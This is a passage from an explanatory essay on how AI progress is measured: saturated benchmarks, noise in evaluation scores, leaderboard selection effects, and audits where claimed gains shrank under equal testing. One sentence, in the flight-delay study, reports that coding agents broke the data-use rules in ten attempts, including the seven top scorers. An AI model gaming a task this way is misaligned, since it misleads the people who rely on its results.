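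Epoch AI found that growth in the top ECI score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, and notes that growth in METR's time horizon accelerated by 40% that October. The obvious explanation is the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. Lewis offers another explanation, that both measures might share a similar distortion. Many benchmarks since 2024 test maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit reasoning models, and their *α* values average about 1.5 times those of older benchmarks. METR's task set combines very short software actions with much longer tasks, and its acceleration begins near the point where models moved from one group to the other. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, and this explanation is hard to test because reasoning models and the new benchmarks arrived at about the same time.

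The argument counts equally against "AI is improving exponentially" and "AI has hit a wall" when no scale is named. Some comparisons still make sense without one. Newer models are better than older ones if they reliably beat them across a wide range of tasks. But if one model is better at maths and another at reading images, even their order depends on how much weight each skill gets. People can sometimes rank the sizes of gaps too. In Lewis's example, the difference in democracy between the United States and North Korea is plainly larger than the difference between Iceland and the United States, although democracy has no unit.

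Comparisons on fixed tasks also remain valid, since the same people can test an old and a new system on the same images or programming problems. So do statements that name their scale, such as "the error rate on this test halved in four years". Lewis regards money as perhaps the least bad general measure, because the price customers will pay for a better model shows what it is worth to them. Lewis also leaves open the possibility that AI will one day have a proper unit. Early mercury and alcohol thermometers also disagreed with each other before physicists had a theory of temperature.

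### Saturated benchmarks

The logistic curve shows why progress on a single benchmark so often seems to stop. Suppose a model's capability rises by one unit a year, starting two units below the difficulty of a benchmark with *α* = 1. Its yearly scores will be 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The gains grow from 15 points to 23, then shrink to 15, 7 and 3, even though the model improves at a constant rate. Anyone who began watching at 88% would think progress was stalling.

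Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied how common this is. They call a benchmark saturated when the differences between the top models are too small to distinguish from measurement error and the scores are near the highest level that any model seems able to reach. If only the first condition holds, they call the benchmark stagnated.

They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They then added widely cited benchmarks and dropped those that were rarely used, poorly documented or not purely text, which left 60 language-model benchmarks. Twenty-three researchers recorded the age, size, format and other properties of each.

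Their saturation index starts with the gap between the best score, *s*₁, and the fifth best, *s*₅. They divide the gap by its standard error, an estimate of how much it would vary by chance, to get *R*. The index is

*S* = exp(−*R*²)

which is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with its error and close to 0 when it is large. For a test with *n* questions, they calculate the error as if it had only √*n*, so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate the results.

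Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues count as high, and 14 of those had at least 0.9. That share depends a lot on the formula's use of the square root of the number of questions. Suppose the best and fifth-best models score 90% and 88% on a test with 1,000 questions. The index is 0.94, which is very high, but if the formula used 1,000 instead of its square root, the index would be 0.13, which is low. When the team made this change for their benchmarks, the ranking stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five bands. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the claim that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated.

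Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated. Of those less than two years old, 43% had a high saturation index, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though this difference could be due to chance. In a model that considered all the recorded properties together, age and size had the most consistent effects, and larger tests were less saturated. Some of the effect of size comes from the formula, because adding questions shrinks the standard error and so lowers the index even if the scores are the same. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, but this is weak evidence because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Benchmarks with open-ended questions were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones.

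If the five best models all score about 20%, the index is high even though they have stagnated far below the ceiling, and a new kind of model may later pull ahead. Akhtar and colleagues say this has happened before, for example when reasoning models arrived. They also note that scores can be low because the test is faulty, citing OpenAI's finding that in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, many of the tasks models often failed had checks that rejected correct solutions. A flat line on one benchmark can therefore mean mastery, a faulty test, too few questions or a real limit, and the line alone cannot show which.

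### GPT-4o and o3

OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 show how far two reasonable measures can diverge. In December 2026, Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version combines internal and public benchmarks. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists these values:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's version of the ECI |
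|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, loss fell by about 0.2%, which would be too small to see on most charts. Capability rose by 22 points, slightly more than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on Epoch AI's scale. The result does not seem specific to Anthropic's index. Epoch AI scores o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1, with a 90% confidence interval for o3 of 145.3 to 148.5. Anthropic's score for o3 is slightly higher, but the difference is small compared with the 22-point gain.

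*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. When OpenAI released o3, it reported another tenfold increase in both the compute used for reinforcement learning and the amount of reasoning the model does when answering. Some of the 22 points therefore come from letting the model work longer on each question. That part of the gain counts as progress in what the best available system can do, but not all of it counts as progress in what a model can do for a fixed cost per answer.

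Constantin could reveal the missing progress on ImageNet by plotting the same error rates on a logarithmic scale. Replotting the losses of 0.904 and 0.902 can't show what o3 gained, because the loss is measured before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss figures also come only from its own code, but the choice of text made little difference for models with public weights. Ivanov found that their capability rose at constant loss about as fast whether the loss was measured on code, web text or a mixture.

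GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3, with a loss of 0.876, but scores 12 points lower on the index, so which model looks better depends on the measure. oaoage reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index. Kaplan still considers loss an excellent research tool because it helps predict how strong a model will be after pretraining.

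## How much results vary when nothing has improved

Even on a single scale, a team that trains the same network twice, or runs the same model through the same test twice, usually gets two different scores. Premise 2 of the stall argument compares a decade of progress with this kind of variation, so its size and sources matter.

| Source of noise | What differs between two results | What reduces it |
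|---|---|---|
| Training | Random starting weights and the order of the training data | Repeating the training and averaging |
| Questions | Which questions happen to be on the test | More questions |
| Answers | The words a language model picks, partly at random | More answers per question, or more questions |
| Tuning | How long, and how luckily, a team searched for good settings | Equal and repeated searches for every method |
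| Setup | Prompt, software, hardware and time limits | The same suitable setup for every model |
| Selection | How many results someone chose the best one from | A retest of the winner on new questions |

A longer test reduces the noise from questions and answers, and the part of the selection effect that this noise causes. It doesn't reduce the variation from training, tuning or setup. If a badly formatted prompt lowers one model's score by three points, a test ten times as long will only measure that loss more precisely.

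### The error of a single score

Suppose a test has *n* questions, drawn at random from all the similar questions its makers could have written, and a model gets a share *p* of them right. The standard error of its score is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The standard error for a model that scores 80% on 1,000 questions is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. In 95% of such tests, the score will be within 1.96 standard errors of the model's true accuracy, or about 2.5 points either way. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

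When two models take separate tests, each score has its own error. The standard error of the difference is √(SE² + SE²), or about 1.8 points in this example. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives 3.5 points, so a smaller lead could easily be luck.

The formula treats every question as independent, which can make a test look more precise than it is. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several questions wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports a standard error of 1.34 points for an Anthropic model on DROP after allowing for this, compared with 0.44 from the simple formula. DROP is therefore about as precise as a test of 1,000 unrelated questions.

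### Comparing the same questions

Most comparisons give both models the same questions, and a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Comparing the models question by question therefore gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them. Suppose model A gets 820 of 1,000 questions right and model B gets 800. On 900 questions, both are right or both are wrong. Of the other 100, only A is right on 60 and only B is right on 40. The standard error of the difference is then about √100 / 1,000, or one point, so A's two-point lead is just large enough to be statistically significant. If the models had been tested on separate sets of 1,000 questions, the standard error would have been 1.75 points, and the same lead could easily have been luck.

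In general, if *r* is the correlation between the two models' results on each question, the standard error of the difference is

√(SEᴬ² + SEᴮ² − 2*r* × SEᴬ × SEᴮ)

A correlation of 0.5 lowers the required lead in the 80% example from 3.5 points to 2.5. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that 0.5 is a good rule of thumb for many benchmarks when each model answers each question once. However, the method needs every model's result on every question, so it can't be used with only total scores.

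Wang also separates data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. Their variances add up to the total variance. Pairing reduces data noise, and averaging several answers to each question reduces prediction noise. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, if researchers do neither, two models that solve about half the problems must differ by 11 points for the difference to be distinguished from noise. Either step alone lowers this to 8 points, and both lower it to between 2 and 4.

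In paired comparisons, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise, so it is worth asking models the same questions repeatedly. But some researchers rerun a test several times and report the spread as if it were all the noise. Wang objects that this leaves out data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. If one model always gets the same 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another always gets the same 52, repeating the test will show no variation. The two-question lead is still weak evidence that the second model is better, because another 100 questions could easily reverse it.

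### Picking the best of many results

Suppose 50 teams each test a new method once. All the methods are equally good, and each result has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best result will be about 2.2 points above the true score.

| Equally good methods tested | Average lead of the best result over the true score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 points |
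| 10 | 1.5 points |
| 50 | 2.2 points |
| 100 | 2.5 points |
| 1,000 | 3.2 points |

If these results go onto a leaderboard one at a time, the record will rise even without progress. The *n*th result has a 1 in *n* chance of being the best so far, so 50 results will produce an average of about 3.5 new records after the first entry. The gains also shrink, with the record rising 1.5 points over the first ten results and only one more point over the next 90. A plot of the records alone would therefore look like diminishing returns, even though the field had never improved.

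Luck produces somewhat smaller leads on real leaderboards, because all the models usually answer the same questions. An easy set of questions raises every model's score, so only luck that the models don't share affects which one ranks first. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the lead of the best of 50 models falls from 2.2 points to 1.6.

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much selecting the top entry on a real leaderboard inflates its score. Xu and colleagues repeatedly ranked the models on a random sample of a benchmark's tasks, measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full benchmark, and scaled this excess down to the noise of the full benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks, two of 173 entries shared first place with 79.2%. The paper estimates that selection inflated this score by 0.9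 points, and that 13 entries are too close to separate from the leaders. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. To test the method, Xu and colleagues chose winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. Subtracting the estimated inflation cut the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, but seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points, so many announcements of a new best model were weak evidence that it was better than the last one. Models still improved over the year as a whole. The median rise was 0.8 points, so the seven largest rises add up to at least 5.6 points, much more than picking out lucky scores can explain.

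Developers can also pick their best result before publishing any. On Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two models' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 in the weeks before it released Llama 4. The paper simulated how much this would raise a score but gives inconsistent figures, about 100 rating points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. Some of the gain could be real, because the versions may differ in quality and testing helps a company find the better ones.

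### Variation between training runs

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues measured noise from training on five tasks, which were labelling images, marking objects in images, two language tasks and predicting which protein fragments bind to a molecule of the immune system. For each source of noise, they trained a network 200 times, changing that source and keeping everything else fixed. Resampling the data caused the most variance. Changing the random starting weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the order of the training data. To measure the effect of tuning, they repeated the whole search for good settings 20 times, and the results varied about as much as they did with different starting weights.

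The total noise was about as large as the typical published improvement on these tasks. Bouthillier and colleagues then simulated running two methods once each and declaring a winner if the gap was at least that large. This procedure declared a false winner about 10% of the time when the methods were equally good, and missed the difference about 75% of the time when one was meaningfully better. At least with a threshold this high, noise in single runs therefore hides real improvements much more often than it creates false ones.

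Averaging more runs helps less than researchers might expect if the runs have too much in common. Suppose a team tunes a network once, splits the data once and then trains it *k* times from different starting weights. If each result has variance *σ*² and any two results have correlation *ρ*, the variance of the average is

*σ*²/*k* + *ρσ*² × (*k* − 1)/*k*

The first term shrinks towards zero as *k* grows, but the second approaches *ρσ*². With a correlation of 0.5, the average of even an unlimited number of runs would be no more precise than the average of two independent ones. When Bouthillier and colleagues changed only the starting weights between runs, they found about this limit in the task where doing so helped most. Also changing the data split and the other random choices made the averages much more precise with almost no extra computation.

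*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) trained 20 language models with a billion weights each, changing only the starting weights in ten and the order of the data in the other ten. It also scored copies saved during training. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the last 30 copies from a run differed by as much as 1.7 points. Benchmarks on which the late copies varied a lot also tended to vary a lot between training runs, so developers can estimate the noise without training a model again.

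Whether noise of this size matters depends on how far apart the models' scores are. Heineman and colleagues define a benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores divided by the average score, and its noise as the standard deviation of scores across copies of one model saved late in training, also divided by the average. They tested whether small models trained on 25 different datasets could predict which datasets would be best for a larger model. The ratio of signal to noise predicted how well this worked on a benchmark, with a correlation of 0.79, but neither signal nor noise predicted it well alone.

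### Variation between tests of a finished model

Scores on short tests can vary widely even without new training. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each on mathematics tests (*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, 2025). Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME'24, which has 30 questions worth 3.3 points each, and by up to 13 points on AMC'23, which has 40 questions.

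Scores also depended on the testing setup. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, moved scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on five computer clusters with different hardware produced differences of up to 8 points on AIME'24. One model scored 22.2% with one testing program and 17.7% with another, although such differences were usually a point or two. Leaving out the prompt format a model had learned during training lowered its score.

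Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested several published methods with the same software and hardware, averaging ten runs on the short tests. One starting model scored 28.7% on AIME'24. Open-RS1, a version with extra reinforcement learning, scored 28.9%, although its developers had reported large gains for the Open-RS models. Another version, DeepScaleR, scored 37.0% and was the only one in this group with solid gains across the tests. Reinforcement learning helped much more when developers applied it to models that had not yet learned to reason. It raised one such model's score on the 500 questions of MATH500 from 51.7% to 73.5%, far more than noise could explain.

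Longer tests give steadier scores, but coding agents' scores still vary by a few points between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested 12 combinations of model, software and temperature ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of each combination's ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was typically about 1.5 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model repeat itself exactly, did not remove the variation, because the order and precision of the computer's arithmetic still change slightly.

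Agents amplify these small differences. In two runs on the same bug at temperature zero, a model wrote the same first 93 tokens. It then wrote that it would "search" for a piece of code in one run and "check" it in the other. One run put its fix in the wrong place and failed, while the other looked through more of the code and succeeded.

The number of runs needed to detect an improvement of *d* points is about

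15.7 × *σ*² / *d*²

for each agent, where *σ* is the standard deviation between runs. This gives an 80% chance of finding the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point gain takes nine runs of each agent and detecting a one-point gain takes 36. A discovery worth a fifth of a point would take almost 900. Ten such discoveries would therefore be practically impossible to confirm one at a time, but nine runs each of the oldest and newest agents would probably reveal the two points they add together. It is much easier to detect a decade's progress than any of its small steps.

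Results can vary even more on a single task than on an average over hundreds. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They scored each program by the chance that it ranks a late flight above an on-time one. Six combinations of agent and model made 52 attempts each. The standard deviation between identical attempts was typically 0.0107, slightly more than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst combinations' averages. When they compared agents using three attempts each, the weaker one scored higher 28% to 44% of the time.

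They also tried a larger model, which was better on average by 0.0091. That is more than seven times the standard error, so the improvement was almost certainly real. Yet when single attempts from each model were compared, the smaller model won 28% of the time. Ten of the 312 attempts broke the rules on how to use the data, including the seven with the highest scores, so picking the highest score would have rewarded rule-breaking as well as luck.

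Newer models' scores do not always vary less between runs. *EvoWeb* (2026), a web programming benchmark, ran its whole test three times. Claude Fable 5's scores had a standard deviation of 0.004, compared with about 0.025 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. The 0.001 gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 is therefore too small to show which is better. The standard deviations are only rough estimates because they come from three runs.

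The computers that run an agent's programs can affect scores as much as these random differences. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, with six different limits on computing resources. The model scored 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Strict limits ended some attempts when memory use briefly surged, and loose limits let the agent install large software packages it could not otherwise use. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the tests used the same documented setup.

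Repeating a test cannot correct for faulty questions either. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks. Fixing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but left their ranking almost unchanged, so the defects had little effect on comparisons between agents tested on the same version. But comparing an old agent's score on the faulty version with a new agent's score on the corrected one could make the repairs look like progress.

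### Why noise matters more near the ceiling

The standard error gets smaller as accuracy approaches 100%, but the room for improvement shrinks faster. On a test with 1,000 questions, two independently tested models that score around 80% must differ by 3.5 points for the difference to be statistically significant, which is less than a fifth of their remaining errors. At around 99%, they must differ by only 0.9 points, but that is almost nine-tenths of the remaining errors.

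Each halving of the error rate is also much harder to detect than the last. Each model must answer about 100 questions for a cut from 20% to 10% to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. A cut from 2% to 1% takes about 1,100 questions, and a cut from 0.2% to 0.1% takes about 11,500. Even if a field kept halving its error rate at a steady pace, its benchmark could eventually have too few questions to show the improvement.

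MNIST is close to this limit. The improvement in its record from 23 errors to 21 could easily be chance, because each count has a standard error of nearly five. Mislabelled images make improvement even harder to detect, because their number stays the same while real mistakes become rarer.

Noise can also become a bigger problem if real improvements shrink for other reasons. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, model a field in which reviewers judge papers by signs of quality such as benchmark gains. If reviewers check nothing more directly, the correlation between their scores and the papers' true value is

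1 / √(1 + *r*)

where *r* is the variance of the reviewers' errors divided by the variance of true value. When the two variances are equal, the correlation is 0.71. If the differences in true value then shrink to a third of their former size while the errors stay the same, *r* rises to 9 and the correlation falls to 0.32. Reviewers would find it much harder to recognise the better papers, even though they had become no less careful. This is a theoretical result, and You and colleagues only sketch how someone might measure *r* in a real field.

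Harder tasks can restore the gaps between models' scores. Terminal-Bench 4.0 dropped saturated tasks and set its computing limits using Anthropic's method, which led to fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0.

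## Research fields where a decade of gains shrank under equal testing

The best evidence for Premise 2 comes from audits, in which researchers compare many years of a field's published methods on equal terms. In several fields, most of the claimed progress disappeared.

### Document search

Progress in document search appears to have stalled for a decade before the deep learning boom. In *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues collected results from papers published between 1998 and 2008. Many of the papers claimed significant improvements, but scores on the standard test collections had not risen overall. "A decade of development has not, it appears, led to better systems," they wrote. A related paper, *Improvements that don't add up* (2009), points out that a lack of overall improvement can go unnoticed because most researchers report results only from their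 own experiments.

Ten years later, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019) checked whether neural networks had changed this in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*. They looked for every paper from 2005 to 2018 that used Robust04, a collection of documents and 249 search topics from a 2004 competition. They found 109 with usable scores, 18 of them on neural methods. The score was average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a system ranks relevant documents near the top.

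The best entry in the 2004 competition scored 0.333. Only six of the 109 papers beat it, and the highest score, 0.369, dated from 2009. A third of the papers used a baseline worse than the median competition entry. In 60% of the papers, even the best result was below what RM3, an older technique that adds related words to a query, scored on its default settings. Some of the papers were about speed or theory and weren't trying to raise accuracy, so these figures make the field look a little worse than it was.

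Yang and colleagues then tuned an RM3 system, which scored 0.303, and had five neural models re-rank its results. Only DRMM made a statistically significant difference, raising the score to 0.315. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) describes a similar comparison in which most neural methods failed to beat well-tuned keyword search on this collection. Other researchers replicated that finding with more methods and completely different software.

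Jimmy Lin, who co-wrote the audit, had started the argument by complaining that it was easy to find neural search papers that beat only weak or badly tuned baselines (Lin, 2018). He took it back a year later in *The neural hype, justified!*, which appeared online in 2021. He changed his mind because of BERT, a language model that Google had released in late 2018. BERT learned from a large body of text before it was trained to rank documents, so it depended much less on the few hundred topics in a collection like Robust04.

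The audit also reports NDCG@20, another measure of ranking quality. On this measure, the tuned RM3 system scored 0.451, and DRMM raised this to 0.472. CEDR, a 2019 method built on BERT, scored 0.538. Its gain over RM3 was about four times as large as DRMM's, although experimental details may have differed. Scores on this collection had been flat for about ten years, and nothing in that plateau indicated that a large gain was coming.

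### Recommendations

Recommender systems suggest films, products or articles based on what people have liked before. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, found 18 papers from four leading conferences between 2015 and 2018 that proposed deep learning methods for this task. They asked for missing code and data, waited 30 days, and could reproduce seven of the papers. They ran each neural method with the settings its developers had reported as best. They tuned each simple competitor, such as recommending what similar users liked, with an automatic search that tried 35 settings.

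Six of the seven neural methods did not consistently beat the simple ones. On one dataset, recommending the most popular items to everyone put the right item in the top five 54% of the time, compared with 42% for the neural method. Another neural method, SpectralCF, at first found 50% more of the relevant items than the best simple method, but the test data its developers supplied did not look like a random sample. When the auditors drew random samples themselves, SpectralCF did no better than recommending popular items.

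The seventh method, Mult-VAE, beat the simple methods by 10% to 20%. Its lead over SLIM, a linear model from 2011, was at most 5%, and it had no lead on one common measure. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), a longer audit, reproduced 12 neural methods and found that conceptually simple methods could outperform 11 of them.

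Of all the audits, these two come closest to showing that a whole field had stalled. But they cover only research on public data, so they can't measure how much large companies' private systems had improved. Much of the public data was also small. By 2019 researchers commonly used datasets with a few hundred thousand ratings, while the Netflix Prize had offered 100 million a decade earlier.

### Metric learning

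Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, so that a program can find other pictures of the same bird species or car model. Most new methods are loss functions, formulas that penalise the network for placing images badly. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), Musgrave, Belongie and Lim tested 14 methods from 2006 to 2019 with the same network, image processing and training algorithm. For each method, they used an automatic search to try 50 settings without using the test images, then trained ten times with the best settings and averaged the results.

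Many papers had claimed to more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss, which dates from 2006. When tested equally, the old and new methods performed about the same. The table gives the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbour belonged to the same class. Each trained system combines four networks.

| Test images | GoogleNet, no metric learning | BN-Inception, no metric learning | BN-Inception, contrastive loss (2006) | BN-Inception, best newer method |
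|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 41.1 | 51.1 | 68.1 | 67.7 |
| Cars | 33.9 | 46.9 | 81.8 | 85.5 |
| Online products | 45.2 | 50.7 | 73.1 | 76.2 |

On the bird dataset, no newer method beat the 2006 loss. On the car and product datasets, the best newer method led by 3.7 and 3.1 points respectively, and the 95% confidence intervals were less than half a point either way. Picking the best of 12 newer methods inflates these leads slightly, but by far less than three points. Progress over 13 years was far smaller than the papers had claimed, but it was clearly larger than noise on two of the three datasets.

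The table also shows larger gains from changing the image network. Replacing GoogleNet with BN-Inception added between 5.5 and 13 points before any metric learning. Musgrave and colleagues describe a widely cited 2017 paper that tested its own method on the stronger ResNet50 but compared it with methods that used GoogleNet, so much of the reported gain probably came from the network.

### Pruning

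*What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) gathered the published results of 81 papers and concluded that it was impossible to tell how much progress the field had made. *Science* reported the finding as no clear improvement over ten years, which is easy to misread as meaning that someone had retested the methods and found them equal.

The pruning papers used 49 datasets and 132 network designs, and the most common pairing of the two appeared in only 22 papers. A quarter of the papers did not compare their method with any other pruning method, and another quarter compared it with only one. The papers also disagreed on basic quantities. Three of them put the number of calculations AlexNet needs to label an image at 371 million, 724 million and 1,500 million. Later methods did not consistently beat earlier ones on the same chart, but almost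 none of the papers reported how much results varied between runs.

Blalock and colleagues also pruned more than 800 networks, using five simple rules such as removing the smallest weights. The best rule depended on the network, how much of it they removed and which measure they used. Removing the smallest weights across the whole network gave higher accuracy for a given size, but removing them layer by layer gave higher accuracy for a given number of calculations. In one case, two runs that differed only in their random seed ended with 61% and 88% accuracy.

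The papers consistently showed that pruning can shrink networks a great deal with little or no loss of accuracy, that many methods beat removing weights at random, and that switching to a better network design generally helps more than pruning. Some of the new methods repeated old ones, so a list of published methods overstates the number of discoveries. A 2015 paper, for instance, reintroduced a rule from 1989. Comparing methods remained a problem after the audit, and in 2023 *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* was still examining what makes a comparison fair.

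### Optimizers for language models

The same thing has happened more recently with the optimizers used to train language models. An optimizer is the rule for changing a network's weights after each batch of training data. Most developers have used one called AdamW, although many papers have claimed that newer optimizers train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared ten of these optimizers with AdamW on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights. On the smaller models, they adjusted one setting at a time for every optimizer, including AdamW, until no change helped. For the largest models, they predicted the best settings from the results on the smaller models. They defined the speed-up as the amount of data AdamW would need to reach the same loss, divided by the amount the new optimizer used.

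| Optimizer | Claimed speed-up | Measured on small models | Measured at 1.2 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2× | about 1.3× | about 1.1× |
| Soap | 1.4× | about 1.3× | about 1.1× |
| Mars | 2× | under 1.2× | not tested |
| Sophia | 2× | no significant gain | not tested |

Many earlier papers had compared their optimizers with AdamW using settings copied from GPT-3. Changing just the learning rate, which controls the size of each step, made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million weights. An optimizer no better than AdamW could therefore have appeared twice as fast. Soap's developers had tuned their baseline separately, and their claim was the closest to the measured result.

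At 1.2 billion weights, Muon's remaining advantage in loss over AdamW no longer improved benchmark results. Models trained with AdamW averaged 67.2% across ten benchmarks, and those trained with Muon averaged 67.0%. Wen and colleagues predicted from the trend that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights, at least with a modest amount of training data.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, suggests that the decline with size is not inevitable. It introduced Hyperball, which holds the overall size of each weight matrix and of each update constant. With Hyperball, Muon's speed-up at 1.2 billion weights was 20% to 30% instead of about 10%, and it grew with longer training. A model with 8 billion weights trained with Hyperball also ended with a loss 0.04 lower than one trained with AdamW. But the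 team chose the settings for both 8-billion-weight runs by hand, so that comparison does not meet the standard set in the first paper.

Which method wins can also depend on what researchers hold equal. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) tested Muon and AdamW on two small language models and two small image-labelling tasks, trying 23 settings for each method. After training on the same data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired runs. With equal training time, Muon still won on images, but AdamW won on language because the basic version of Muon they used processed data less than half as fast as AdamW. Better software can remove most of that slowdown. Wen and colleagues cite work that cut Muon's extra computation per step to under 10%, and the developers of Kimi K2, a large Chinese model, trained it with a variant of Muon.

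### How small gains come to look large

Researchers have a strong incentive to report an improvement. Lin describes a "win" as practically a requirement for publishing at a top search conference. The easiest way to get one is to compare a new method with a weak baseline. Suppose an old method scores 60 on its default settings and 66 when tuned well. If ten teams each invent a method that also scores 66, all ten can report a gain of six points over the default settings. Those gains add up to 60 points, but none of the new methods beats the tuned old one.

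Weak baselines also spread from paper to paper. In metric learning, a 2016 paper tested the older losses with poor settings and used only a small part of the information in each batch of images. Most later papers copied its low scores instead of rerunning the old losses. Recommender researchers adopted neural collaborative filtering as a standard baseline, although simple methods beat it on one dataset and a linear model beat it on another.

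Gains over a strong baseline aren't always additive either. When two search methods rely on the same clue about which documents are relevant, using both is little better than using one. This is why Yang and colleagues added neural models to a strong system instead of testing them alone.

Unequal tuning is harder to detect than luck because a score that comes from better settings stays high when someone repeats the experiment, while a lucky score tends to fall. The improvement is real, but the old method would also have improved with the same search. Methods also differ in how much they depend on tuning. Akhtar and colleagues found that a single randomly chosen setting left Muon 13.7% worse on average than its best setting, compared with 7.5% for AdamW. With the best of ten settings, both were within 1% of their best. A team that tries only one or two settings could easily misjudge which method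 is better.

Researchers are also free to choose their datasets and the methods they compare against. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found more than 20 public datasets in use, most of them in only one or two papers. Lin complained that authors chose which competing methods to include in their results tables and often left out better ones. This can happen without dishonesty, because a team may not know about a stronger result on a dataset few people use.

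Many researchers also choose their settings by looking at test scores, which textbooks forbid. Musgrave and colleagues found this in most metric learning papers. The practice may harm comparisons less than people assume. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately tuned models this way on two image or signal datasets and three language tasks. This biased the scores, but the ranking of the models stayed essentially the same when all of them were tuned this way.

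### The rebuilt ImageNet test

Researchers had been choosing models by their scores on the same ImageNet images for almost ten years, so its gains seemed likely to shrink under a new test too. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built one for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. They took 10,000 photographs from the original website and a similar period, and hired people to select them using much the same instructions as before. They tested published models ranging from methods older than AlexNet to the best of 2018. They did the same with 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark.

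Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. But the ranking hardly changed, and the gains survived:

| Model | Original ImageNet images | New images |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| Best model on the original images (2018) | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| Gain | 26.4 points | 28.2 points |

The margin of error on the new test was about one point, so the gains from six years of progress were far larger than noise. Across all the ImageNet models, each extra point of accuracy on the old images came with about 1.1 extra points on the new ones, and on CIFAR-10 the figure was 1.7. If later models had only learned the peculiarities of the old images, each extra point on those images should have come with less than one on the new test.

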